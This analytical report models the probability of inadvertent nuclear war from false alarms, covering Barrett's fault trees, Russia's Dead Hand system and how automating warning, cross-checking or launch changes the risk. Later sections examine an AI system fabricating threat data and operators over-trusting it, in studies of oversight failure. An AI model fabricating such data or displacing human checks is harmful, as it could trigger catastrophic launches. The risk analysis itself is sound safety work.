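Barrett and colleagues estimated the rate of nuclear terrorism from Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of security experts. The most common answer was a 5 percent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and 79 percent of the experts expected terrorists to carry it out. Together these figures give about 0.004 terrorist attacks a year. To risk inadvertent war, an attack must also take place in the United States or Russia, resemble a missile attack by the other country, and lead to a Missile Attack Conference. Barrett and colleagues had no data for these three probabilities, so they let each vary from 0 to 1. The probabilities average one-half each, and together they reduce the rate to about 0.0005 a year.

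For terrorism, the simulation gives a median of 0.0006 a year under Danger Calm, compared with 0.01 for Missile Attack Conferences caused by ordinary false alarms. Under Safe Calm, the terrorism figure drops to 0.0000008 because the attack has to happen by chance during the 14 hours of crisis each year.

That last step assumes that terrorists don't time their attack to coincide with a crisis and that the attack doesn't cause one. Barrett and colleagues list both assumptions among the model's weaknesses. If every such attack led to a crisis, the figure would be about 600 times higher. Terrorism would still be a small part of the total, but the Safe Calm figure shows how much a single independence assumption at an AND gate can change an estimate.

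### Ten thousand runs

Barrett and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with randomly drawn inputs, because a calculation with averages would give a single answer without showing how uncertain it is. In each of 10,000 runs, they drew one value from every distribution, passed the rates through the gates and recorded an annual probability of war. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into slices of equal probability and samples from every slice, so that extreme values appear in the right proportion.

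With the 10,000 results sorted from lowest to highest, the median is the middle value, and the 90 percent range runs from about the 500th to the 9,500th.

| Annual probability of inadvertent war | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% range | 0.0002–0.07 | 0.00001–0.05 |

The means agree with the hand calculation. Removing the calm branch halves the risk, so the 14 hours of crisis a year account for about as much risk as the rest of the year. An hour of crisis is therefore roughly 600 times as risky as an hour of calm.

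The means are much higher than the medians because the results have a long upper tail. The most likely values lie at the bottom of the range, but a minority of runs produce much higher rates because they combine frequent crises, short decision times and leaders who are likely to launch. The mean is the number to use for the chance of war in the coming year, since it weights each possible rate by its probability. The true rate is as likely to be above the median as below it.

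The range matters more than either. If the risk stayed constant for fifty years, the chance of war over that time would be 1 percent at the low end and 97 percent at the high end. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues report most results to one significant digit and advise readers to weigh ranges and trends more heavily than particular values.

Hellman estimated that deterrence between the two countries fails at a rate on the order of 1 percent a year, close to the Danger Calm median. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because his figure covers every route to nuclear war and the model takes its chance of a crisis from his work.

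### What drives the spread

To find out which inputs mattered most, Barrett and colleagues ranked the 10,000 draws of each input, ranked the 10,000 results, and measured how closely the two orders matched. Four inputs stood out:

- the decision time for low-level alarms
- the yearly number of Threat Assessment Conferences
- the share of alarms that resemble a land-based rather than a submarine attack
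- the probability that leaders launch

The factors' order of importance depends on whether a launch is possible in calm periods. The rate of nuclear terrorism had little influence even though its range was very wide, because ordinary false alarms are so much more common.

More research would narrow some of these ranges more than others. Better records could settle the number of conferences, and knowledge of submarine patrols would help in estimating decision times. But archives cannot show how a future president would respond to a warning of attack in a crisis, so the range for the launch probability would stay wide.

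This method can only rank inputs that vary between runs. Every run uses the same gates, the same exponential formula for resolution times and the same assumption that the inputs are uncorrelated. A mistake in any of these would affect all 10,000 results without appearing in the ranking. For example, the rule that an unresolved low-level alarm counts in a crisis never varies, although it accounts for nearly all of the crisis branch.

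### Why fewer alarms lower the risk so little

Barrett and colleagues also tested a lower rate of false alarms than in the old American figures. The risk fell, but less than proportionally, because the estimator for promotion counts every Threat Assessment Conference that went no further as evidence that the staff can stop a false alarm. With fewer alarms there is less of this evidence, so the estimated chance of promotion rises.

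The calm branch of the hand calculation shows how strong this effect can be:

| Alarm rate compared with 1977–1983 | Alarms a year, both countries | Estimated chance of promotion | Risk from the calm branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.71 | 1 in 65 | 0.0087 |
| Half | 0.86 | 1 in 34 | 0.0085 |
| One-tenth | 0.17 | 1 in 8 | 0.0068 |

Cutting the number of alarms by 90 percent lowers the risk by only 22 percent. In the full simulation, the effect is stronger under Danger Calm than under Safe Calm, and stronger in the means than in the medians.

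Like other estimates from the zero-failure formula, the calm half depends mostly on the length of the record. If there have been many alarms, it stays close to one-third divided by 37 years, or 0.009 per year.

Better sensors would still reduce the risk. The test assumes that false alarms were rarer from 1975 to 2012, and learning that would be much less reassuring than making them rarer from now on. If engineers halved the alarm rate tomorrow, the 63 past alarms would still count as evidence, so the chance of promotion would stay at 1 in 65 and the risk from the calm branch would fall by half.

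### Distant submarines and part-time alert

Barrett and colleagues used the model to test two proposals. David Mosher and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, proposed that each country keep its missile submarines so far from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. Both countries' submarine missiles have the range for this. Pavel Podvig proposed taking missiles off alert part of the time without letting the other side know when. In the simulation, a country's missiles are off alert half the time, and a false alarm during those periods cannot lead to a launch.

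| Median annual probability | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country keeps submarines distant | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both countries keep submarines distant | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country off alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both countries off alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Keeping submarines at a distance lowers the Safe Calm median by a factor of ten. In the hand calculation, nearly all unresolved crisis alarms resemble a submarine attack, and distance would give leaders as long to decide as they have in a land-based attack. The benefit is proportionally smaller under Danger Calm because the calm branch does not include decision time, so the change does not affect it.

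It probably also matters which country moves its submarines. Barrett and colleagues report a single figure for a move by either country alone, but the two countries' leaders have very different amounts of time to decide. In the hand calculation, moving American submarines away from Russia removes 70 percent of the unresolved crisis alarms, while moving Russian submarines away from the United States removes 28 percent. So the United States would make itself safer mainly by giving Russian leaders more time to decide.

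The move helps only if the other side believes the submarines are out of close range. It would need some way to verify where they were, but information precise enough for that might also help it find and sink them. A country could also use the move to convince its opponent that no attack would come from close range, and then launch one.

Part-time alert lowers the risk in proportion to the time spent off alert. If both countries are off alert half the time, half of all false alarms occur when no launch can follow. This reduces the estimated risk more than halving the historical alarm rate would, because it leaves the record of past alarms intact, so the estimated chance of promotion doesn't rise.

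Podvig originally proposed keeping forces off alert most of the time. In the extreme case, both countries would be off alert in every calm period and on alert in every crisis, which would turn Danger Calm into Safe Calm and cut the median from 0.009 to 0.003. The plan relies on secrecy, because a country that learned to detect the other's alert level would know when to strike. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest that each country regularly test whether changes in its own alert level are detectable.

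Neither test measures the effect on deliberate war. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the three authors worked, wrote that analysts should study how each option would affect other risks, including deliberate nuclear war, before recommending it.

### American data for a Russian system

The model assumes that the Russian warning system has the same alarm rates, conference levels and resolution times as the American one, and that only decision times differ. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the real values may differ significantly. Because Russia has less time to decide, an error in its alarm rate has a larger effect than the same error in the American rate. If Russia had twice as many low-level alarms as the United States, the number of unresolved crisis alarms in the hand calculation would rise by 72 percent.

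Later events made the assumption harder to defend. In a 2016 report for RAND, Barrett wrote that Russia had nine or ten early-warning satellites in orbit between 1987 and 1996, but only one operating in November 2015. A system with so few satellites often can't check a radar alarm against a second type of sensor. In one of his scenarios, the only Russian satellite with a view of the northern United States detects flares near the missile fields, and then orbital debris destroys it. The operators have to decide whether they have seen a gas fire or a launch, and whether the lost signal means sabotage.

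Some of the inputs are probably too high. Barrett and colleagues think the survey exaggerated the experts' real beliefs about terrorism, and that a crisis rate based largely on the Cold War overstates the present danger. They note that under Safe Calm, the risk of war is roughly proportional to the chance of a crisis. Uniform distributions also tend to overstate the probability of failures that have never happened.

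Other features make the total too low. The tree includes only failures that someone foresaw, and nuclear operations have continued to produce surprises. In 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that nobody had intended to fly, and in October 2010 controllers lost contact with 50 land-based missiles for 45 minutes. Assuming that leaders wait until the last moment also lowers the total. It's hard to say whether these errors are larger than the ones that make the total too high. Comparing the model's means with the decades without such a war doesn't help much, because it rules out only a mean above 0.08 a year.

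### Three pathways in the RAND report

Barrett's report for RAND has three fault trees, all without probabilities. The first closely follows the 2013 model but leaves out the terrorism events, which Barrett by then considered unlikely to matter. It also replaces "crisis" with "perceived crisis or conventional conflict". This includes crises that only one side notices, such as the Soviet reaction to NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983. The other side then has no reason to be careful. Because such crises occur, counting only those that both sides recognized probably gives too low a value for c.

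The second tree begins with a conventional war near Russia's borders that draws in American forces. The United States then crosses a Russian nuclear threshold, either because it misjudges where the threshold is or because its forces make a mistake. Russia responds with a tactical nuclear weapon, and the exchange escalates to a strategic launch. In one scenario, NATO aircraft bomb Russian command posts to support ground troops, and Russian leaders conclude that NATO is trying to disable their nuclear weapons. The alarm records don't help estimate the risk of this kind of escalation.

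The third tree concerns the Russian system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. Western analysts disagree about how much of it the Soviet Union actually deployed. According to most accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion and its links to the leadership went dead, an officer in a bunker could launch without further orders. A false launch would require all of the following:

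- a working system
- a perceived crisis, or a conventional war with the United States
- a decision to switch the system on
- something that resembles a nuclear explosion near Moscow
- a loss of communications at about the same time
- an officer who lets the launch go ahead

A meteoroid could be mistaken for the explosion. About eight a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. In October 1990, American satellites at first registered one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event. If these explosions are spread evenly over the globe, one will occur within 100 kilometers of Moscow about every 2,000 years. The chance that such an explosion would coincide with a crisis and an unrelated communications failure is tiny.

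A nuclear terrorist attack on Moscow is more worrying, because the explosion could cut communications too. One event would then meet two of the conditions, so multiplying their separate probabilities would badly understate the risk. The officer in the bunker would see exactly the signs he had been told to expect from an American attack, with little other information and perhaps an hour to decide.

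Dead Hand could also reduce the risk in the first tree. If Russian leaders trust it to retaliate after their deaths, they have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Barrett reports that, for this reason, some analysts consider it less dangerous than launch on warning. An estimate of its overall effect would have to subtract the launches it prevents from those it causes, and his trees contain no numbers for either.

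### Later uses of the model

In 2018 Baum and colleagues included the 2013 model in their wider set of 14 scenarios without updating its inputs. They condensed it to a false-alarm rate multiplied by three probabilities, one for each step from a display conference to a launch, with separate versions for calm, crisis, ordinary alarms and terrorism.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, cite the model in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The report traces fault trees and event trees back to a 1975 safety study of nuclear power plants. Engineers can test many of a power plant's parts and count how often they fail, but for nuclear war, identifying the scenarios and judging their probabilities are both major difficulties. The National Academies suggest that decision-makers may learn more from narrower questions, such as whether the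 nuclear forces' communications work as intended, than from an estimate of the total risk. The submarine test is a question of this kind, since it compares two versions of the same system and many of the uncertain inputs are the same in both.

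## Putting an automated stage into the model

Barrett and colleagues' tree ends with a person who decides whether to launch. An automated stage could take over that decision, or any step before it, so that a machine's output takes effect without a human decision. The effect on the risk depends on which step the machine takes over and how often the people who used to do it were right.

### Machines that set each other off

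The most extreme version is an early one by Bereanu, a mathematician in Bucharest. In *Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System* (1983), he argued that two opposing nuclear arsenals in an arms race turn over time into a single stockpile that can set itself off at random because of errors in the warning software, which he thought nobody could eliminate. Faster missiles, or missiles stationed closer to their targets, drastically raise the probability. Bereanu gave conditions under which self-activation happens with probability 1, and concluded that the saying "we shall have to live with nuclear weapons" contradicts itself.

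Even a small yearly risk of war leads to a probability of 1 if it stays constant for long enough. At 1 percent a year, the chance of war is 63 percent over a century and above 99.99 percent over a thousand years. The probability stays below 1 only if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the risk started at 1 percent a year and halved every ten years, the chance of ever having such a war would be about 13 percent. Bereanu's conclusion therefore depends on the direction of the arms race, and he also described how cuts in the arsenals could minimize the probability.

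In his loop, each side's warning system automatically triggers its launch system, which sets the launch probability (q) to 1. The Soviet half does not raise the chance that an American false alarm starts a war, because by then the Soviet sensors are detecting a real attack. But the loop can also start on the Soviet side, so if the two systems are equally reliable, twice as many false alarms can set it off.

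Marsh objects that the model leaves out the people in the chain, and that is a good answer for the American system of 1985. But Bereanu expected computers to take over more and more of the decisions, and we can't tell from a description of the 1985 system whether that would happen.

Marsh was less reassuring about the Soviet half of the loop. She called automatic or quick launch a preeminent design goal for Soviet land-based missiles, and cited Anatoly Alexandrov's 1983 announcement that the Soviet Union would adopt a policy of "automatic massive retaliation" if new American missiles went into Western Europe. Even so, she found it unimaginable that the Soviet Union would keep its forces ready to launch on warning in peacetime.

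People can form a similar loop without any automatic launch. As the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation points out, one side's alert can provoke the other's, which then seems to confirm the original alarm. If each alert provokes another on the opposing side with probability r, the chance of at least k further alerts is r^k. If people pause often enough to keep r at 0.5, the chance of at least six further alerts is 1.6 percent. If automated alert procedures raised r to 0.9, it would be 53 percent. Bereanu's loop corresponds to r = 1, where every alert provokes another.

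### Four places where automation enters

With the share of unresolved alarms written out, the basic formula is

annual risk = λ × exp(−w/y) × q

Automation can change each of the four quantities.

Automating signal classification changes the false-alarm rate (λ). Machines already did part of this work in the 1980s. Marsh lists radars in California and Massachusetts that detected objects and began tracking them automatically, and two in the southern United States that used pattern recognition on objects in space. People still decided which signals became serious alarms. Between 1977 and 1983 they passed six of 999 possible threats to a Threat Assessment Conference, or 0.6 percent. If a classifier took over this screening and wrongly passed 1 percent, serious false alarms would rise from 0.86 to 1.4 a year. If it passed 0.1 percent, they would fall to one every seven years. But the state would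 lose that gain if it also monitored ten times as many signals.

Automated cross-checking changes the mean resolution time (y). If the decision time is 16 minutes, cutting y from 3.5 to 2.5 minutes lowers the share of unresolved alarms from 1.0 to 0.17 percent. A program that compares all the feeds within seconds might achieve that, but it could also make alarms harder to resolve. Saltini and Pan (2024) warn in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that people often can't tell how an AI system reached its conclusion. If officers needed an extra minute to work out why the machine had reported an attack, y would rise to 4.5 minutes and 2.9 percent of alarms would stay unresolved.

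Faster procedures lengthen the decision time (w). Marsh allowed three minutes for carrying out a launch order. If machines cut this to one minute, a leader with 16 minutes to decide would have 18, and the share of unresolved alarms would fall by 44 percent. The extra time helps only if the leader waits, and a leader who receives a finished recommendation at minute five may see no reason to wait.

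A slow procedure can even be a safeguard. Marsh pointed out that if the system predicts an impact in 10 minutes and the officers are still conferring after 15, there was probably no launch. She called the extra time a possible "blessing in disguise". A procedure that takes two minutes ends too soon for anyone to recognize the mistake from the absence of explosions.

Automatic launch sets q to 1 and can also remove the waiting time. If a machine fires as soon as an alarm meets its condition, the staff have no time to find the error, so w is effectively zero and exp(−w/y) is 1. The rate of mistaken launches is then λ.

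The table shows how much each change would multiply the annual risk, starting from a baseline with a decision time of 16 minutes, a mean resolution time of 3.5 minutes and a launch probability of 1 percent.

| Automated stage | A helpful change | A harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying signals | Half as many false alarms: × 0.5 | Twice as many: × 2 |
| Cross-checking | One minute less to resolve an alarm: × 0.16 | One minute more: × 2.8 |
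| Faster procedures | Leaders wait two minutes longer: × 0.56 | Leaders act two minutes sooner: × 1.8 |
| Automatic launch at the deadline | None | Launch probability rises to 1: × 100 |

### Launching without a decision

Barrett and colleagues did not model automatic launch, but their inputs allow a rough estimate of its effect. The following figures are this report's own calculations from the average values in their tree.

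| Who decides | Calm branch, per year | Crisis branch, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, as in the 2013 tree | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Leaders who refuse 99 times in 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| A machine that always launches | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.047 |

Compared with the 2013 tree, automatic launch triples the risk in calm periods and doubles it in a crisis. The increase is this small because the tree already assumes that leaders would launch in a third of cases in calm periods and half in a crisis. If leaders would instead refuse 99 times in 100, automation would raise the risk a hundredfold, from one mistaken launch in about 2,100 years to one in about 21 years.

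The automated system has the same risk in both comparisons. Disagreement about how leaders would behave affects only the estimate of how much safety the state loses by replacing them. Anyone who believes that human judgment has kept the danger low should therefore expect automatic launch to raise it the most.

The distributions that Barrett and colleagues chose allow for increases this large. They imply a 10 percent chance that automation would raise the risk during a crisis more than tenfold, and a 1 percent chance of a more than hundredfold increase. In calm periods, these chances are 19 and 2 percent.

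Before leaders decide whether to launch, the staff have to promote a serious alarm to a Missile Attack Conference. The staff would promote one false alarm in 65 during calm periods, based on the tree's average figures. If software promoted every alarm instead, the calm-period risk would be 65 times as high, even if the president still controlled the launch. Automating the launch but leaving promotion to the staff would triple the risk, and automating both would multiply it by 195. In a crisis, the multipliers would be 8, 2 and 16, respectively.

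A promise to keep a person in charge of the final decision therefore doesn't cover the step that stops the most false alarms in this model. The one-in-65 figure is uncertain, though, because it comes from the zero-failure estimator.

The alarm record gives a cruder upper bound. If the United States had launched automatically at every Threat Assessment Conference from 1977 to 1983, when conferences averaged 0.86 a year, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year would have been 58 percent. If the Soviet Union had used the same rule and had the same alarm rate, the chance of at least one by either country would have been 82 percent.

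A sensible automatic rule would have done better. A machine connected directly to the sensors would not have fired in June 1980, and as far as is known, none of the six conferences would have met a rule requiring two types of sensor to agree.

The bound also depends on people having already screened the alarms. A machine that did its own screening would have faced about 143 possible threats a year. If it had launched in response to every one, the expected time to a mistaken launch would have been less than three days.

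### A standby system as an AND gate

Russia's Perimeter, or Dead Hand, works differently from automatic launch on warning, because a false radar track alone can't trigger it. The conditions for a false launch in Barrett's RAND report form an AND gate:

rate of false launches = a × d × k × h

Here a is the fraction of time the system is switched on, and d is the yearly rate of events near Moscow that resemble a nuclear attack. The probability that such an event coincides with a loss of contact with the leadership is k, and the probability that the officer on duty lets the launch go ahead is h. If the system needed no officer, h would be 1.

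Barrett gave no probabilities, so the values below are illustrative. Unless the table is marked otherwise, the system is on during the 14 hours of crisis per year in the 2013 tree. The meteoroid rate is one explosion near Moscow every 2,000 years. The terrorism rate assumes that a tenth of the world's nuclear terrorist attacks would be in Moscow.

| Case | a | d | k | h | Expected wait for a false launch |
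|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteoroid | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 250 million years |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.5 million years |
| Nuclear terrorism, no officer | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.7 million years |
| Nuclear terrorism, system always on | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5,600 years |

Terrorism is the greater danger because a real explosion could also cut communications, which raises k. Leaving the system on permanently multiplies the risk by about 600, while removing the officer only doubles it. If the officer would refuse 99 times in 100, removing him would multiply the risk by 100, so the estimated importance of the human step again depends mostly on a guess about how someone would behave.

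The large effect of activation supports one recommendation in Barrett's report. As the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summarizes it, the United States should do what it can to make Russia less likely to activate the system.

Multiplying averages underestimates the risk during a war, because war can make two of the four conditions much more likely to be met at the same time. Russia might keep the system on throughout, and conventional attacks might repeatedly cut contact with the leadership. With a at 1 and k at 0.5, the chance that a meteoroid causes a false launch during a 30-day war is about 1 in 100,000. That is still small, but it is roughly 30,000 times the risk in an average month under the table's assumptions.

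Perimeter could also prevent mistaken launches by giving Russian leaders a reason to wait, and the same numbers can be used to estimate roughly how large that effect would need to be. In the hand calculation for the 2013 tree, false alarms in Russia during crises cause about 0.007 mistaken launches a year. If faith in Perimeter made leaders 1 percent less likely to launch, it would prevent about 250 times as many mistaken launches as terrorism would cause through the system. If leaders would launch in only one case in 100 even without Perimeter, it would still prevent about five times as many as terrorism would cause. This holds only if Russia switches the system on during crises and leaves it off otherwise. If the system were left on all the time, it would cause more false launches than a 1 percent change in the leaders' behavior could prevent.

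### What a human check adds

Many proposals for automation keep an officer who must approve what the machine reports. Multiplying the machine's false alarm rate by the officer's error rate gives the rate of accepted false alarms only if the machine's mistake has no effect on the chance that the officer makes one too. In that case, a machine that raises one false alarm a year and an officer who wrongly accepts 1 percent of alarms would produce, on average, one accepted false alarm a century.

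Engineers have dealt with this problem in nuclear power plants, where a second operator may repeat the error of the first. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's method, from Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, starts with N, the probability of an error on the second task considered alone, and adjusts it for five levels of dependence. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) restates the formulas, which analysts have used for decades. The table applies them to an officer who checks a machine that has already made a mistake.

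| Dependence on the machine | Chance that the officer also errs | With N = 1% | With N = 0.1% | Accepted false alarms, with N = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 1% | 0.1% | One in 100 years |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 5.1% | One in 17 years |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 14% | One in 7 years |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 50.05% | One in 2 years |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% | One a year |

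With high dependence, an officer who would normally make one error in 100 accepts about half of the machine's false alarms. Training that cuts his own error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent only lowers the chance that he accepts a false alarm from 50.5 to 50.05 percent. Reducing the dependence from high to low lowers that chance to 6 percent, even if his skill stays the same.

Deference is one source of dependence. Saltini and Pan warn that operators may trust an AI system so much that they don't examine its output properly, or distrust it so much that they hesitate when speed is critical. Hesitation could cause them to miss a real attack. An officer who doesn't believe a machine's correct report that an alarm is false will also take longer to resolve the alarm.

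The officer and the machine can also make the same mistake even when the officer does not defer to the machine, because some harmless events are hard for both to distinguish from an attack. Suppose 2 percent of harmless events are difficult in this way. The machine and the officer classify each event separately, and each mistakes half of the difficult events and one in a thousand of the rest for attacks. Each is then wrong about 1.1 percent of the time. Yet when the machine is wrong, the officer is also wrong 46 percent of the time, because most of the machine's mistakes involve the difficult events. The simulated attack data of November 1979 would have been a difficult event for anyone who saw only the display.

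The remedy for officers accepting a machine's false alarm depends on why they accept it. Telling them to be more sceptical might reduce deference, but it won't help much if they have the same misleading data as the machine. An officer who telephones the sensor site gets information that a fault in the central computers can't have altered. Even then, a warning display may still influence people after a contrary report. On 3 June 1980, bomber crews started their engines after NORAD had reported no sign of a launch.

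Herberger and Boring show that the handbook's formulas satisfy Bayes' rule only when the two errors are equally likely. If the machine errs 10 percent of the time and the officer errs 1 percent of the time overall, the officer can be wrong in at most 10 percent of the cases where the machine is wrong, but the high-dependence formula gives 50.5 percent. Their alternative takes the midpoint between independence and the largest possible dependence, which gives 5.5 percent. If both err 1 percent of the time, their method gives 50.5 percent, the same as the handbook's formula.

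The objection therefore matters most when the machine makes many more mistakes than the officer. It also depends on what N means. If N is the officer's error rate when he works alone, adding the machine can raise his overall error rate, so the limit of one in ten no longer applies.

Herberger and Boring add that one error can make the next less likely, which the handbook's formulas don't allow for. This may have happened in June 1980, when the staff did not raise the second alarm to a Threat Assessment Conference. An officer who has recently seen a machine fail may check it more carefully, at least for a while.

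In May 2021 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published a newer model in which analysts look for the reasons for the dependence. They examine how a first failure changes the conditions for the next action and which mental processes it affects. For a warning system, they would examine how the machine's alarm affects the officer's attention, workload and remaining time. That should give a better description than a label such as "high", but analysts would still need evidence about how warning officers behave. The handbook's five levels come from power plants, so they only illustrate how large the effect could be.

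### A fabricated threat and a numerical limit

Saltini and Pan propose judging automated nuclear command systems by the risk they produce, an idea they take from civil nuclear safety. Regulators there once mainly prescribed safety features, but they increasingly set a required result and let the operator choose how to achieve it. The NRC illustrates this with a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a rip cord or an automatic device. In 1986 the NRC set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

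Saltini and Pan suggest, as a general goal for nuclear command, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. As an example of a measurable limit, they propose keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. They count a launch caused by a false warning as accidental. They argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop is hard to verify and doesn't guarantee that the risk is low.

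Their example is an event tree that begins when an AI system "hallucinates", or fabricates, data about a threat. On one branch, other systems detect and correct the error automatically. On another, human operators check the original data from the warning system and find no sign of the threat. If both safeguards fail, the false data moves up the chain and becomes the basis for recommending a strike. War follows only if every safeguard fails, including any judgment by the leader who receives the recommendation.

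Saltini and Pan don't assign probabilities, so this example assumes that the AI fabricates a threat once a year, the automatic correction misses 1 percent of these errors, operators miss 1 percent of the errors that remain, and leaders launch in 1 percent of the cases that reach them. The table also applies the handbook's formula for high dependence.

| Case | Correction fails | Operators fail | Leaders launch | Yearly risk | Compared with the limit |
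|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 10 times |
| Operators highly dependent | 1% | 50.5% | 1% | 1 in 20,000 | 500 times |
| Operators and leaders highly dependent | 1% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 1 in 390 | 25,500 times |

Even three independent safeguards that each stop 99 percent of errors don't meet the limit unless the AI fabricates a threat no more than once in ten years. If operators and leaders both tended to accept the AI's output, the maximum would be once in about 25,500 years. The limit covers the combined risk from all starting events, so fabricated data can account for only part of it.

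The tree suits random errors better than errors caused deliberately. Saltini and Pan also worry about cyberattacks, and an attacker could wait for a crisis and disable the automatic correction at the same time. Multiplying the average failure rates would then understate the risk, as it does when a war affects several of Perimeter's conditions at once.

An AI system can also meet their general goal of not making matters worse and still exceed their numerical limit. The 2013 tree has a mean risk of 0.02 a year without any AI, which is 200,000 times the limit. Even the low end of its range, 0.0002, is 2,000 times the limit. An AI system that halved the mean risk would meet the general goal but leave the risk at 100,000 times the limit. A state would need to decide whether the limit applies to the whole command system or only to the risk that AI adds.

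Saltini and Pan accept that fault trees and event trees handle human behavior and organizational culture poorly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They still think trying is worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. They also want to keep several layers of safeguards, as the NRC does for reactors.

### Current uses and the case for fewer errors

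Most official interest in AI concerns steps before the launch decision. In 2024 Saltini and Pan reported that General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, saw potential for AI to automate data collection, streamline processing and speed up data sharing with allies. He also called for research into unexpected behavior by AI models and how their errors could spread. Other nuclear powers often present AI as a way to help people make faster and better-informed decisions, though their statements cover more than nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan described the discussion of AI's effects as largely speculative, because nuclear systems are secret and AI changes quickly.

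The political commitments concern the last step, the use of nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States endorsed human control over that step in a joint document in 2022, and the American and Chinese leaders did so in Lima on 16 November 2024. Not every nuclear-armed state has made this commitment, and there is no simple way to verify it. A state that kept it could still automate the classification of signals, the cross-checking or the choice of which alarms reach its leaders.

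There is a good case that this kind of automation could reduce errors. Saltini and Pan think AI is in principle well suited to combining large amounts of data from different sources and identifying objects. Several past alarms came from failures at these tasks. A program that compared the sensors' output with the command posts' displays could have exposed the faulty circuit in June 1980 within seconds. Better matching against a catalog of objects in space might have identified the falling rocket body in October 1979 and the satellites that confused radar operators in October 1962. None of these uses would require a machine to decide on a launch.

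How much this would lower the risk depends on which alarms the machine resolves. In the earlier example, 5 percent of alarms were slow to resolve. If a machine resolved all the quick ones instantly and left the slow ones to people, it would reduce the number of unresolved alarms by only 6 percent with a decision time of 16 minutes, because nearly all of them were slow ones. With a decision time of 5 minutes, it would reduce the number by 76 percent. Automating the quick alarms therefore helps most when the decision time is short. When it is longer, a machine has to help with the slow alarms to reduce the risk much.

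A classifier that reduces false alarms could also change how people respond to those that remain. The earlier crisis example assumed one expected attack a year and a sensor that detects 99 percent of attacks. If a classifier cut false alarms from one a year to one every ten years, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 50 to 91 percent. Officers would be right to trust alarms more, but that trust would extend to the false ones. If the probability of launching on a false alarm rose from 1 to 20 percent as a result, the risk of inadvertent war would double despite the tenfold drop in false alarms.

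## Recalculating for a weaker state that shortens the human role

The 2013 tree describes two countries with large arsenals and several kinds of sensor. A weaker nuclear state has a small arsenal, few sensors and reason to fear that a first strike would destroy its forces or kill its leaders. That fear gives it a stronger motive to respond quickly or automatically, even though it has less time and equipment to catch a false alarm.

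In a 2018 literature review, Baum and colleagues found only a handful of studies that modelled or estimated the probability of nuclear war. Some dealt with the spread of nuclear weapons in general, but none focused on India and Pakistan or on North Korea. Bereanu's loop and Barrett's tree for Dead Hand include automatic launch, but both concern the superpowers. An estimate for a weaker state therefore has to start from assumptions about how the inputs change.

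| Input | Compared with the superpowers | Likely effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 5 to 10 minutes between neighbors, against about 30 | Less time to find an error |
| Sensors | Fewer, perhaps of only one kind | Fewer alarms, but each is harder to check |
| Crises | More frequent in South Asia | More alarms arrive at a dangerous moment |
| Fear of decapitation | Greater | Leaders delegate or automate the launch |
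| Alarm volume | Probably low in calm, high in a conventional war | More chances for a mistake when tension is highest |

### Five minutes between neighbors

Flight time changes the most. Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003) calculated in *Early Warning in South Asia* that ballistic missile flight times between India and Pakistan can be as short as 300 seconds.

The textbook formula for a projectile gives a rough idea of why. It ignores the air, the curve of the Earth and the time the engine burns. A missile that starts at speed v and angle θ then covers a distance R = v² sin(2θ)/g and stays up for T = 2v sin(θ)/g, where g is 9.8 meters per second squared. Eliminating v gives

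T = √(2R tan θ / g)

At 45 degrees, the angle that needs the least speed, a missile takes 300 seconds to cover 440 kilometers and 350 seconds to cover 600. Lowering the angle to 30 degrees cuts the 600-kilometer flight to 266 seconds and needs only about 7 percent more speed. (For 10,000 kilometers the formula gives 24 minutes, which is too short, because the curve of the Earth matters at that range.)

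Other estimates are similar. NTI, an American nuclear security organization, estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian Pralay would reach Islamabad in less than six. Scientific American gives five to ten minutes for an Indian missile to reach Pakistan's capital, nuclear command posts or bases.

A 350-second flight leaves 2.3 minutes for a decision after Marsh's allowances of 30 seconds for detection and three minutes for carrying out the order. If the mean resolution time is 3.5 minutes, as in the American estimates, 51 percent of false alarms will still be unresolved when that time runs out.

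Mian and colleagues also considered radars and infrared satellites of the quality that India or Pakistan might obtain. They found that both would give about the same warning time, at best enough to confirm that the signals were genuine. The American system can get a satellite alarm first and a radar reading some minutes later, but in South Asia the two would arrive at about the same time. Mian and colleagues concluded that leaders would have no time to consult or deliberate, so any response would have to be "predetermined and automatic". If that response was launch on warning, they saw a significant likelihood of war from false alarms.

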